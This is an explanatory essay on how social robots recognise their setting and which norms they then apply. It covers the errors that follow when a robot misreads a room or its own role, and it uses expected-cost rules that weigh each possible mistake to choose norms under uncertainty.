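# When a robot misreads the social setting it is in

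## How a robot gets from a scene to a set of norms

A social robot is one that works among people and has to behave in ways they find acceptable. What they find acceptable depends on the setting. *Mind the Context* (de Graaf, Dell'Anna and Gunes, 2026) gives the example of starting a conversation, which may be fine in a crowded home but disruptive in an office meeting. The robot therefore needs to know people's social rules and which of them apply where it is. To determine which apply, it uses what it sees, hears or has learned from people to classify its surroundings as a kind of social situation, such as an office or a street. This step is called setting recognition. If the robot chooses the wrong situation, it can follow a set of rules exactly and still behave badly, because those rules are for a different setting.

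Take a delivery robot in a hospital where offices and patients' rooms share the same corridors. It brings a box to a door that stands half open. Through the gap its camera picks up the end of a table, a chair with a coat over the back, and somebody's feet. Suppose the hospital has given the robot these rules:

| | Office | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking | Knock once and go in | Knock, announce the delivery, stay outside until someone answers |
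| Volume | Ordinary speaking voice | Low voice, no alert sounds |
| Camera | No rule; it stays on for steering | Off, or turned to the floor, past the doorway |
| Waiting | If the person is busy, leave the box on the desk | If a nurse or doctor is with the patient, come back later |

A robot that applies office rules in a patient's room drives in with its camera running, though the patient may be half dressed. In an office, a robot following the rules for a patient's room stands in the corridor and speaks too quietly for an accountant wearing headphones to hear. These examples are invented, but they are close to the nurse-assistant robot that *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses as its illustration. That robot should be quiet in a patient's room, and should announce itself when it delivers medication there.

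### Norms and settings

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context. Enough people in the community must follow the instruction, and enough of them must demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits. For example, people insist that others queue for coffee, but not that they put milk in it. Norms can require, forbid or permit an action, and they vary in strength from "suggested" to "required".

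The C in this definition is the setting, the kind of social situation the robot is in. The same paper lists the space, the time of day, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the robot's own role as parts of the setting, so a room label alone doesn't fully describe it. All the norms that apply in a setting make up its norm set.

In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) examined 58 papers that used the term "social context" and found that only four defined it. One defined it as the positions and velocities of nearby agents, and another as the angle at which two agents approach each other. Such definitions may be enough for steering through a crowd, but they don't help a robot at the half-open door tell a seated patient from a seated accountant, because both have the same position and velocity.

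### How closely people tie norms to places

In *The Silence of the Library* (2003), Aarts and Dijksterhuis tested whether seeing a place brings its norms to mind. They showed 50 students a picture of a library or an empty railway platform and told some of them that they would visit the place afterwards. Students who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for those who had only looked at the library picture and 578 for those who expected to visit the station. In a second experiment, 69 students read words aloud, and those expecting to visit the library spoke about 1.3 decibels more softly than the station group.

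The voice result deserves some suspicion because it is a social priming finding, and such findings have a poor replication record. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, gathered 70 close replications. None of the 52 run by independent teams produced a significant effect in the original direction. The review excludes studies that measure only how readily a word comes to mind, so its findings don't cover the word-recognition result, but 50 students is a small sample.

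Asking people directly gives better evidence. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, recruited 100 people online and showed each person pictures of four everyday scenes from a pool of eight, including a library, a cave, a restaurant and a jogging path. People had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is allowed to do there. Other participants typed what one is not allowed to do, or what one is supposed to do. The researchers then took the seven most often named permitted actions for each scene, 56 in all. Only five appeared in more than one scene. For the library, 84% of people named reading and 68% named studying. For the jogging path, 87% named walking and 87% named running.

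In a second experiment in the same paper, 360 people saw the same pictures with 14 ready-made actions per scene, seven from that scene's own list and seven from the lists of other scenes. When asked which actions were permitted, they accepted 97.2% of the local actions and 66.1% of the imported ones. They accepted fewer imported actions in the library (43%) and more on the jogging path (75%). The actions people think of in a setting are nearly unique to it, but the actions they permit there overlap a good deal with those they permit elsewhere. On these averages, a robot that used the permissions from the wrong scene would do something out of place about one time in three.

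Duties also vary more between scenes than bans do. In a related study with 80 participants, Malle and colleagues compared the ten most common answers for each of eight scenes and found that 87.5% of the things people are supposed to do appeared in only one scene, compared with 46% of forbidden things. This suggests that a robot with the wrong norm set will more often miss a duty than break a ban, since many bans (do not block the doorway, do not take people's belongings) apply in more than one scene.

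### From camera to action

The design that Malle and colleagues sketch for their nurse assistant runs in four steps, and the delivery robot can follow the same ones.

The robot first collects images and sound, its position on the building map, and whatever people have told it, for instance in the delivery order.

The robot next has to recognize its setting. The designers would begin with about a dozen broad settings, such as hallway, nurses' break room and patient's room, and train a neural network to sort images into them. They would then add finer variants, such as a patient alone, with a visitor or with a doctor. These variants share most of their norms but differ in a few, so a robot can identify the room correctly and still misread the setting if it misses that an examination is under way. A fixed checklist of features would be brittle. Malle, Bello and Scheutz think it more plausible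 that the robot combines many clues into an overall likelihood, so it can still recognize a patient's room when the bed is out of view. Norms can also serve as clues, since everyone whispering in a corridor narrows down where the robot might be. Malle, Bello and Scheutz also describe an alternative in which the robot doesn't label the setting, and single features, such as someone's phone or a person giving a speech, each activate their own norms.

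Once the robot has labeled the setting, it retrieves the matching norms. Malle and colleagues picture the robot's norms as a cube with dimensions for settings, actions and strengths, in which each setting is one slice. The robot treats any action without an entry in that slice as irrelevant. This is efficient, but it makes misreadings harder to notice. The office slice in the example has no entry for cameras, so a robot that mistakes the patient's room for an office never checks whether cameras are allowed.

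More recent systems retrieve text. In *RobotEQ* (2026), a test of robots' social behaviour, each robot role has a nine-part document of norms on topics such as spatial distance, physical contact, and privacy and dignity. A language model drafts the document and experts revise it. The system then selects the document by the robot's role, for example teaching assistant, and places it in the prompt of the model that controls the robot. A delivery robot has the same role at both doors, so its document would have to cover both rooms, and the model would still have to work out which passages apply.

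Finally, the robot looks for a way to reach its goal that violates the norms in its set as little as possible, giving strong norms more weight than weak ones. Malle and colleagues propose a scale from −1 for the strongest ban to +1 for the strongest duty. Efficiency can also be a norm, but a mild one, at perhaps 0.3. The duty to wait outweighs it in a patient's room, but no norm opposes it in an office, so there the robot drives in.

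Neither retrieval nor planning checks the label, so both can work perfectly even when it is wrong. When a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text) chooses the actions, these steps may not be separate. The model receives a picture and a task and returns a plan, and it may not produce a label that anyone can inspect.

### What the uncertainty interval leaves out

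Norms are themselves uncertain, and Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, offer a notation for this. They write a norm as

`D_C^[α, β] A`

where A is the action, C the setting, and D one of three operators: obligatory (O), forbidden (F) or permitted (P). Thus `O_Lib^[0.9, 1] quiet` means that in a library being quiet is obligatory, with strong support. `F_Lib^[0.3, 0.6] talking` is a much shakier belief that talking there is forbidden.

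The two numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that allows some of it to stay uncommitted. The lower number, α, is the weight of evidence for the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. Whatever lies between them settles nothing either way. An agent that knows nothing starts at [0, 1], and an agent with no doubt left holds [1, 1]. With each observation it moves both numbers by the same rule:

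`new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value given the observation`, with `p₁ + p₂ = 1`

As observations accumulate the interval narrows, and its centre moves towards the share of people who endorse the norm.

All of this holds given C. The interval expresses only how sure the agent is that talking is forbidden in libraries. Whether the agent is in a library requires a separate number, the probability of the setting given what the robot has sensed. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the support for "the camera must be off" is [0.9, 1] for patients' rooms and [0, 0.1] for offices, and that a robot at the door assigns the two settings equal probability. Averaging the intervals gives [0.45, 0.55]. The robot could hold the same interval if it knew where it was but the people there disagreed about cameras. Another look at the room would settle the matter only if the uncertainty were about the setting,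 and a robot that stores only the averaged interval cannot tell which kind of uncertainty it has.

A simulation in the same paper shows a related problem in learning. Two agents move from a library into a boardroom and learn what is permitted from people's survey answers. The first agent always knows which room it is in, while the second becomes unsure near the threshold. In the survey, 42% of people said that talking is permitted in the library. The first agent ends with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for this norm, which contains the survey figure. The second ends with [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but excludes it. Near the threshold, it had also counted boardroom observations, where everyone accepts talking, as evidence about the library, and the extra data narrowed its interval. These are single runs of a small simulation, but the mechanism is general enough that a robot unsure of its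 setting can become falsely confident about a norm.

### Three errors that look alike from outside

Suppose a nurse sees the robot roll into a patient's room without waiting for an answer. She cannot tell from this what went wrong.

The robot may have misread the room as an office, in which case the remedy is to correct the label. Malle and colleagues imagine a human teacher telling the robot, "No, we aren't in the patient room".

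A robot can recognise a room correctly and still have the wrong norms for it. For example, it may have no rule about waiting, or may rank that rule below punctuality. A better camera would not help, because the robot already knows which room it is in. Its teacher has to add the rule or change the rule's strength.

A robot can also identify the setting and the norms correctly but fail to carry out its response. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI models run a robot in simulated households, scores the attempted response separately from the success of the commands. Several weaker models often wrote a suitable reply without issuing the command to speak, so the resident heard nothing. In episodes about one family's holiday customs, the older GPT-4o attempted an appropriate response in 56% of cases and passed 37%. GPT-6 Astra attempted one in 88% and passed 85%, so execution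 now causes few of the best models' failures.

Ignorance of norms also seems to be a shrinking part of the problem. *LUDIUS* supplies the household's rules. When the researchers reversed some of them, so that children came before elders at the table, models that had passed under the original rules passed again in 56 of 57 cases. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 predicted people's average judgement of 555 everyday scenarios more accurately than any human participant did, although all the models in the study shared some systematic errors. Neither test requires the model to work out from a camera image what sort of place it is in.

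*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows a social norm that its instructions leave out. It uses 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach an ordinary goal politely or rudely. Gemini 3 Pro, working from the image, followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised this only to 24.5%. Giving it a written description of the relevant objects and positions, with no norm in it, raised it to 67.1%. When the researchers stated the norm, the model followed it in 70.4% of scenes.

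The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because people wrote them and had already picked out the facts that mattered, while nobody checked whether the retrieved norms fitted the scene. Even so, the gap is wide and indicates that most of the difficulty lies in reading the scene. The study cannot show how much of that difficulty is misreading in the strict sense, because its error labels separate faulty perception from failure to infer the norm, and a misreading can fall under either. For example, a robot may correctly identify the bed, the curtain and the person lying down, and still mistake the room where doctors sleep on night duty for a patient's room.

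## What goes wrong when the setting is misread

A robot may mistake the doctors' night-duty room for a patient's room even though it has categories for both. In other cases, the robot may have no category for the place, or the place may serve several purposes. The situation may also change after the robot has labelled it, or the robot may be wrong about its own role there. A better camera would help with only some of these errors.

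### Two known settings confused

A recognition system typically scores every setting it knows and reports the highest-scoring one, so it easily confuses rooms that look alike. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) tested a robot that had to learn both the rooms and their norms. They took Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, to ten places on the Pennsylvania State University campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens.

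A person steered the robot into each place, where it turned its head, filmed for about 20 seconds, and compared the images with averages stored from earlier places. If they were too unlike all of these, the robot reported an unknown kind of place; otherwise it named a category. The experimenter then typed in the correct label each time, whether or not the robot had been right. Five of the places belonged to a category new to Pepper and five to one it had already seen, and it was right about four out of five in each group. With only five trials per group, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The first place was also easy, since the robot presumably had no stored category to confuse it with.

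Once it had the label, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions the place permits, choosing the actions at random. The experimenter based the answers on earlier research into people's norms. Pepper stored them as the intervals introduced above, with [1, 1] for permitted, [0, 0] for not permitted, and something in between when the two places in a category drew different answers. A dash marks an action Pepper never asked about.

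| Is it permitted to... | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| be quiet | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] |
| listen | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | – | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| watch | [0, 0] | – | [1, 1] | – | [1, 1] |
| walk | [1, 1] | – | – | [1, 1] | – |

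The paper's text gives watching in the library as an example of a question the robot never asked, but the table has [1, 1] in that cell. The table is probably right, because two places with three questions each yield six answers per category, and every column, including the library's, adds up to six if one counts the in-between cells twice.

If Pepper followed this table and mistook a kitchen for a bathroom, it would stop using its camera, although the kitchen permits watching, and would keep its voice down unnecessarily. This would make it less useful but probably wouldn't offend anyone. If it mistook a bathroom for a kitchen, it would film where filming is forbidden and might talk loudly. If it mistook a bathroom for an office, the result would depend on how it treats missing entries, because it never asked whether offices permit watching. In the design that Malle and colleagues sketched,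 an action without an entry counts as irrelevant, so Pepper would again film in the bathroom. Confusing the classroom with the library would matter much less, since the two columns give nearly the same rules for speech.

These swaps are hypothetical. Pepper learned the table but never acted on it, because Ayub and Wagner left the step from norms to actions for future work. The experimenter also corrected Pepper when it misread a place. Without those corrections, Pepper would have recorded the answers it got there under the wrong category, and most cells in the table are based on a single answer.

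### Recognition can itself break a norm

The paper defines "watch" as capturing images through the camera for processing, which Pepper did to find out where it was. It filmed for about 20 seconds in each of the two bathrooms before it could ask whether filming was allowed, and the answer it eventually recorded was no. Pepper discarded the images after learning from them because the learning method requires it, but the norm in the table concerns taking pictures, not keeping them.

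A more accurate recognition system would not remove this problem, because the robot has to look at a setting to label it, and the label determines whether looking is allowed. The delivery robot at the half-open door has a similar problem. While it stands in the corridor, it technically follows the hospital's camera rule, but its camera already shows somebody's feet.

A robot could avoid some of this by using its position on the building map or the text of the delivery order. It could also use sound, which Pepper's table permits it to listen for in bathrooms, but the evidence that this works is weak. In *Social Context Perception for Mobile Robots*, Nigam and Riek (2015) trained classifiers to tell study, dining and lobby areas apart. The best sound-only classifier was right for 74.3% of the test samples, but 810 of the 1,090 samples came from lobbies, so a program that always answered "lobby"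 would have scored the same.

### Places the robot has no category for

Many image classifiers can only choose among the categories in their training data. Sünderhauf, Dayoub and colleagues (2015), in *Place Categorization and Semantic Mapping on a Mobile Robot*, describe how this limits a robot that drives around a university campus. Their neural network knew 205 kinds of place and spread its probability over those 205 whatever the camera showed. For the campus tests they cut the list to 13, among them office, corridor, kitchenette and food court, and gave every other category a prior probability of zero. The robot then updated its estimate for each category with every new image:

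`new estimate ∝ prior × fit of the new image × previous estimate`

If a place has a prior of zero, its product is zero however well the image fits, so the robot can't choose it. The list of 13 places had no bathroom, so a robot that entered one would have had to call it something else, perhaps a kitchenette because of the sink and the tiles, and further looking would not have changed that. Restricting the list stops the robot from reporting places that the campus doesn't have, and in the researchers' tests it made the labels much steadier. But it works only if the person who writes the list includes every kind of place the robot might enter.

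When the robot was tested in a campus supermarket with large windows, it labelled the areas near the glass as botanical garden and car park, the outdoor categories on its list. The list also had an entry for classrooms but none for lecture theatres, which may help explain why the robot labelled only 44.5% of the lecture theatre images correctly.

Sünderhauf and colleagues added a way to teach the robot new categories without retraining the network. As an example, they taught it "door" with 80 pictures of lift doors and under a minute of training. It then found eight of the ten doors in a set of offices and corridors, and raised two false alarms, one over a wooden plank on a wall. But somebody first has to notice that a category is missing. Pepper's test for unfamiliar places doesn't require this, but it still failed one time in five. The only mistake the test can make with a new kind of place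 is to judge it familiar, so Pepper must have taken the place for one of the categories it already had.

### Places with several uses

A robot's label for its setting may be correct but too coarse. Nigam and Riek collected their data in a student centre and a university library, both of which had places where people studied, ate or waited. The library, for example, had a café and a study area. A robot that correctly identifies the building as a library and applies library norms will whisper to people having lunch, and one that learned its norms in the café will chat to people revising for an exam.

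The researchers had a robot approach people in these areas and ask whether it could interrupt them. They report that people agreed in 55 of 169 cases. They tried to predict the answer and the type of area from ten seconds of images and sound, but an early version of their system did far worse on data from later months. What people were doing could change within a few metres and between lunchtime and the next class, so the robot could not have relied on a fixed map of the building to judge whether to interrupt.

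In *Rethinking the semantic classification of indoor places by mobile robots* (2026), Mozos, Hernandez and colleagues argue that some apparent recognition errors are accurate. If a classifier's output is split between "kitchen" and "office" for a table where somebody works from home, both labels are correct, and they propose that the robot keep both. Their maps divide one living room into an office corner, a storage corner and the living room proper. When a robot searched for household objects, these maps kept the search short even if an object was not in its most likely place, whereas a robot with one label per room had to search much further.

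A robot looking for a mug can check the kitchen and then the office corner, losing only a little time. Following norms is harder because they can conflict. In Pepper's table, loud talking is allowed in the kitchen but not in the office, so the robot cannot apply both sets of permissions at a kitchen table where someone is on a work call. Mozos and colleagues suggest distinguishing compatible confusions (a kitchen can be an office) from incompatible ones (a corridor cannot be a toilet), but leave this for later work. Even when two labels are compatible, the robot must still work out which one's norms apply at the moment.

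### Settings that change while the label stays

Because the updating rule above includes the previous estimate in each new one, a robot's past images count as heavily as its latest. This helps when a single blurred frame would otherwise make the robot mistake an office for a lobby for half a second, but it is harmful when the setting really changes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each image favours the correct setting by four to one. After ten images of a quiet office, the odds for "office at work" are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Then someone brings in a cake and the office turns into a leaving party. The next ten images favour "party" by four to one, which only brings the odds back to even. A robot that had watched the quiet office for an hour would need to watch the party for about an hour before it favoured "party". Engineers can prevent this by allowing for some chance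 that the setting has changed at every step, or by capping how certain the robot can become. Sünderhauf and colleagues use such a cap in their map, but their published rule for the label itself has none.

Assumptions based on the time of day or a schedule go out of date in the same way. The same researchers demonstrated a route planner that avoids offices during working hours and takes the shortest path through them at night. If a team is working late, the planner will still send the robot through their office.

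A simpler robot may never check whether the setting has changed. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) describes a fight in the car park of a public park in Huntington Park, California. A woman ran to the park's patrol robot and pressed its emergency button several times, and the robot told her to step out of the way. According to Business Insider, it carried on down the pavement, playing a tune and asking people to keep the park clean, while she called the police on her phone. This behaviour would have suited an ordinary afternoon. The robot was still in testing, and the police chief explained that the button was set up to call the manufacturer instead of the emergency number. Reading the scene correctly would therefore not have made the button reach the police, but it could have stopped the robot from playing the tune and telling the woman to step aside. Delivery robots and robotaxis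 have also carried on with their ordinary behaviour at police scenes.

### The right place in the wrong role

Norms often apply to a role and not to everyone in the room. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, build this into their formal model. They call a social situation with its rules an institution, and define it as four sets:

`institution = ⟨objects, roles, actions, norms⟩`

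Each norm links a role to an action and an object or another role. In football, for example, a goalkeeper may handle the ball in the penalty area. To use the model, a robot must identify everyone's role, including its own. If a robot playing as a defender recognises the football match but identifies itself as the goalkeeper, it will pick up the ball.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) applies the model to a robot that wants a pack of batteries from a shop. As a buyer, Robby must pay for the goods at the place of payment before it leaves. The basic version of the shop has only the buyer's role. A robot that restocks the shelves would have no role, and if it took the buyer's, it would try to pay for every box it carried to the stockroom. A customer's robot that applied the staff's norms would leave with the batteries without paying. A system such as *RobotEQ* would load the wrong document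 of norms if the robot's role were wrong.

A robot's role also changes with its errand. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) list safety, comfort, politeness and four other aims for robots that move among people, and say that context decides how much each one counts. For example, when a robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor in a hospital, getting there matters more than politeness. If the hospital delivery robot carries such a drug but mistakes the trip for a routine delivery, it will follow its rules and wait at the patient's door because a doctor is inside.

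The robot can't get any of this from a place label, and the people around it may not agree on its role either. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) summarises field research in which hospital staff treated one delivery robot by turns as an alien object, a machine, a worker and a work partner. Tomic and colleagues' model gives each agent exactly one role, which simplifies the calculations but doesn't fit that hospital very well. People can misjudge the robot's role too. The city of Huntington Park named its patrol robot "HP RoboCop", and Knightscope, the manufacturer, advertises that the public can use the robot's button to reach police dispatchers immediately. The woman who pressed it during the fight had good reason to expect the robot to act as a police officer would, but at the time it could not call the police.

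### How an early error colours later cues

A misreading often corrects itself as the robot sees more of the room, but the place label can also change which objects the robot recognizes. Sünderhauf and colleagues used the label to improve object recognition. For each candidate object, their robot multiplied a score for how much the image looked like that object by how common such objects are in the kind of place given by the label. In a kitchen that was labeled correctly, this raised the share of objects for which the robot's best guess was correct from 0% to 54%.

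The researchers didn't report a test with a wrong label, but we can calculate the effect using invented figures. Suppose a robot in a patient's room sees a box-shaped device and, from the image alone, gives 60% to an infusion pump and 40% to a coffee machine. It believes it is in an office, where coffee machines make up 20% of such objects and pumps 1%. Multiplying the probabilities for each object gives 0.08 for the coffee machine and 0.006 for the pump, so the robot becomes 93% sure that it sees a coffee machine. The method uses only the most likely place label and ignores how uncertain that label is, so a robot that was 51% sure of the office makes the same mistake as one that was 99% sure. If the system also uses objects to recognise places, as many do, the supposed coffee machine then counts as further evidence for the office.

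Vision-language models don't multiply these numbers explicitly, but they show a similar tendency. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) asked four models whether particular objects were present in photographs. On 50 questions about objects that matched the scene, the models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. Scores fell to about 60 when the questions, about the same photographs, concerned objects that clashed with the scene or that the scene suggested but didn't contain. In one example GPT-5, a model from August 2025, overlooked a train in an office, and in another it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

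The drop probably overstates the effect of context, because the test compared different objects in the same photographs, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) avoids much of this problem by editing the pictures, for instance by replacing the laptop on an office desk with an object that doesn't belong there. It too found that the scene helps models name objects that fit and distracts them from objects that don't. Li and colleagues also improved one small model by training it on 600 examples of such mismatches, so training can change the tendency.

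In both studies, the scene was real and the object was out of place. When a robot misreads a room, the object belongs there and is odd only relative to the robot's label. Neither study gave a model a false label to start from. If the mechanism carries over, though, a robot that wrongly expects an office is most likely to miss a bed rail or a drip stand, the objects most likely to reveal its mistake.

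### Why the robot's own check passes

A cautious designer might have the robot check its plan against its norms before it moves. Tomic and colleagues work out such a check in detail. They treat each norm as the set of all courses of events that satisfy it. A plan passes if it lies in every one of these sets:

`plan ∈ ⟦n⟧ for every norm n of the institution`

This test takes as inputs the institution and who holds which role in it. The paper lists identifying the institution in force as a separate problem and doesn't attempt to solve it. Its example is two people with a ball, who might be playing football, basketball or tennis.

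The delivery robot plans to knock once, drive in with its camera on and, if the person is busy, leave the box on the desk. This plan meets all the office norms, but it would violate the norms for a patient's room because the robot doesn't wait for an answer after knocking and keeps its camera on. If the robot mistakes a patient's room for an office, it checks the plan only against the office norms. The check correctly finds that the plan meets those norms, and the log records full compliance. Running the check more often or more strictly would not help, because every run would use the same wrong label.

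The model has one step that could reveal a misreading. Before the check, the robot must match the roles, actions and objects in the norms to things that are there, and be able to carry out every duty with them. If an office norm requires a desk and the room has none, the match fails. But the matching is deliberately loose so that two trees can count as goalposts. As a result, a patient's bedside table will also count as a desk.

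Using a separate AI model as a judge would avoid the shared label, provided nobody passes the label on to it, but the evidence on such judges is not encouraging so far. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 403 videos of people talking with a small tabletop robot and had three trained annotators mark its social errors and successes. They then gave the same material to 18 AI models. None did well on all the tasks, and a large gap to human performance remained. The result is only partly relevant because the robot could not move and the largest category of annotations was the mechanics of conversation, such as taking turns. The models also included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with stronger ones.

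*WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the robot check the assumptions behind an instruction before it acts. A language model spells out what the person has taken for granted, and the system compares this with the robot's model of the world. If the robot has misread the room, the comparison may flag the person's correct assumption as the mistake. The more promising part of the proposal is that the robot's model also draws on smart devices, access records and the institution's rules. Information such as a hospital's bed list doesn't depend on how the robot interprets its camera images.

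People in the room can usually tell that something is wrong, but they don't always show it. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) collects first-hand accounts of robots misbehaving. At one conference, a humanoid robot in the foyer hit a visitor and carried on without acknowledging it. In another account, a robot running on a language model made an inappropriate remark in a noisy, busy place. The person laughed it off and only thought about it again later. A robot that learned from people's reactions could easily have counted the laugh as approval.

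## Acting on the likeliest setting, weighted by the cost of error

If a robot can't rely on noticing a misreading after it acts, it can allow for the possibility beforehand. Many recognition systems give a probability for each setting, and the simplest way to use them is to pick the most probable setting and follow its norms. If the delivery robot at the half-open door assigns 85% to an office and 15% to a patient's room, it would follow office norms by knocking once and driving in with its camera running.

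If the probabilities are right, a robot following this policy misreads 15 of every 100 such doors, and no other policy based on the same evidence would lead to fewer mistakes. But the policy treats all mistakes as equally bad, although driving in on a patient is far worse than waiting outside an office.

### Weighing each mistake by its cost

The expected-cost rule multiplies the cost of each possible mistake by its probability and picks the norm set with the lowest total:

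`best norm set = the N that minimises Σ P(s) × cost(N, s), summed over all settings s`

P(s) is the probability of setting s, and cost(N, s) is how bad it is to follow norm set N in that setting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital sets the cost of using office norms in a patient's room at 20 and the cost of using patient-room norms in an office at 1.

| | It is an office (85%) | It is a patient's room (15%) | Expected cost |
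|---|---|---|---|
| Follow office norms | 0 | 20 | 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × 20 = 3.0 |
| Follow patient's-room norms | 1 | 0 | 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85 |

The robot should behave as if the door leads to a patient's room, even though an office is almost six times as likely. Over 100 such doors, it would lose 300 points by following office norms and 85 by following patient's-room norms.

The same table gives the probability at which the robot should switch. If p is the chance of a patient's room, office norms cost 20p on average and patient's-room norms cost 1 − p. The two are equal when

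`20p = 1 − p, so p = 1/(1 + 20) ≈ 4.8%`

The robot should follow the norms for a patient's room if the probability that it is in one is above 4.8%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the robot should follow the norms of the likelier setting. If misreading a patient's room were 100 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the threshold would fall to about 1%.

The rule is much older than social robots. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule's separation of beliefs from values to the decision theory of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) develops the rule for classifiers, using the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

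Elkan also points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every cost, changes no decision. The hospital therefore needs only the ratio between the costs and doesn't have to say what a point is worth. A rough ratio is enough at this door, because at 15% any ratio above about 5.7 to 1 leads to the patient's-room norms.

The planners in the first section already look for the action that violates the norms least, but only within one norm set. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) studies this minimisation for agents whose norms depend on what they believe. It distinguishes the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts. The cautious robot waits unnecessarily at 85 of the 100 doors, so those decisions are wrong given the facts, although all 100 are right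 given its beliefs. The logic represents whether an agent believes something or considers it possible, but not how probable it is, so a 15% chance and an 85% chance would count alike.

### One action at a time

The robot can choose an action without adopting a whole norm set. Both sets in the hospital's rules begin with a knock, so the robot can knock without deciding which set applies. Elkan calls the general case dominance, where one option is at least as good as another in every setting. The robot then never needs the other option, however likely each setting is.

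For the remaining choices, the hospital can split the 20 points and the 1 point into parts, so each choice has its own threshold.

| Choice | Cost of the office way in a patient's room | Cost of the patient's-room way in an office | Threshold | Best choice at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in, or wait for an answer | 12 | 0.4 | 3.2% | Wait |
| Camera on or off past the doorway | 7 | 0.2 | 2.8% | Off |
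| Ordinary or low voice | 1 | 0.4 | 29% | Ordinary |

The robot waits outside and is ready to turn its camera off, but it announces the parcel in an ordinary voice, so the accountant with headphones has some chance of hearing it. This combination matches neither set of norms, and its expected cost is 0.34 + 0.17 + 0.15 = 0.66, compared with 0.85 for following all the patient's-room norms. Adding the three costs treats the choices as independent, which is only roughly true, since the camera rule matters only if the robot goes in.

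Microsoft researchers used the same method for computer alerts. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) describes a system that estimated which of about fifteen states a person was in, such as concentrated work alone, a conversation or sleep. It based the estimate on desktop activity, the calendar, a microphone and a camera, then calculated the expected cost of each kind of interruption. A telephone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent picture on the screen had the lowest. The system could therefore show the picture when a call would have been too disruptive, without first establishing what the person was doing.

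Deciding on each action separately also keeps the calculation manageable, because a robot that is unsure about 20 separate norms would otherwise have to consider over a million possible combinations. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) considers two shortcuts. The agent can obey the norms whose probability passes a threshold, or it can obey a set of norms drawn at random according to the probabilities it assigns them. Thresholds may suit cases where violations have serious consequences, while random draws help an agent that still has to explore. The table above is a version of the first shortcut in which each threshold depends on how serious the possible errors are.

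### Who sets the costs

Someone has to choose the values 20 and 1 in the hospital's table. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that this kind of planning puts all outcomes on a single scale without an agreed method for doing so. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which most people would reject. Similarly, in the hospital's table, 20 pointless waits outside offices are as bad as one intrusion on a patient, though a patient might object that no number of waits is as bad as an intrusion.

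Kolker and colleagues propose a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. The people who must approve the system choose the moral theories it uses and may rank them. The planner then evaluates each possible outcome as if in hindsight, checking whether it violated a theory when another action would have carried a smaller risk of doing so. It chooses the action least likely to lead to such an outcome.

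Ranking privacy strictly above punctuality avoids giving privacy a numerical weight, but it means that even a one-in-a-million chance of a patient is enough to keep the robot outside every office. A defender of expected cost can add that every policy implies a ratio. If a robot drives in when the chance of a patient is 15%, its policy treats an intrusion as less than 5.7 times as bad as a wait, whether or not anyone wrote that down. I find this reply convincing, but it doesn't settle who should choose the ratio.

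The costs also fall on different people. The patient bears the intrusion and the hospital bears the delay, but the hospital fills in the table of costs. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) avoided this conflict by letting the person who would be interrupted set the cost of an interruption. In one case, the user put it at one dollar when busy and nothing when free. A program built on the system could also offer a slider to set how costly an interruption can be before the computer holds the message back.

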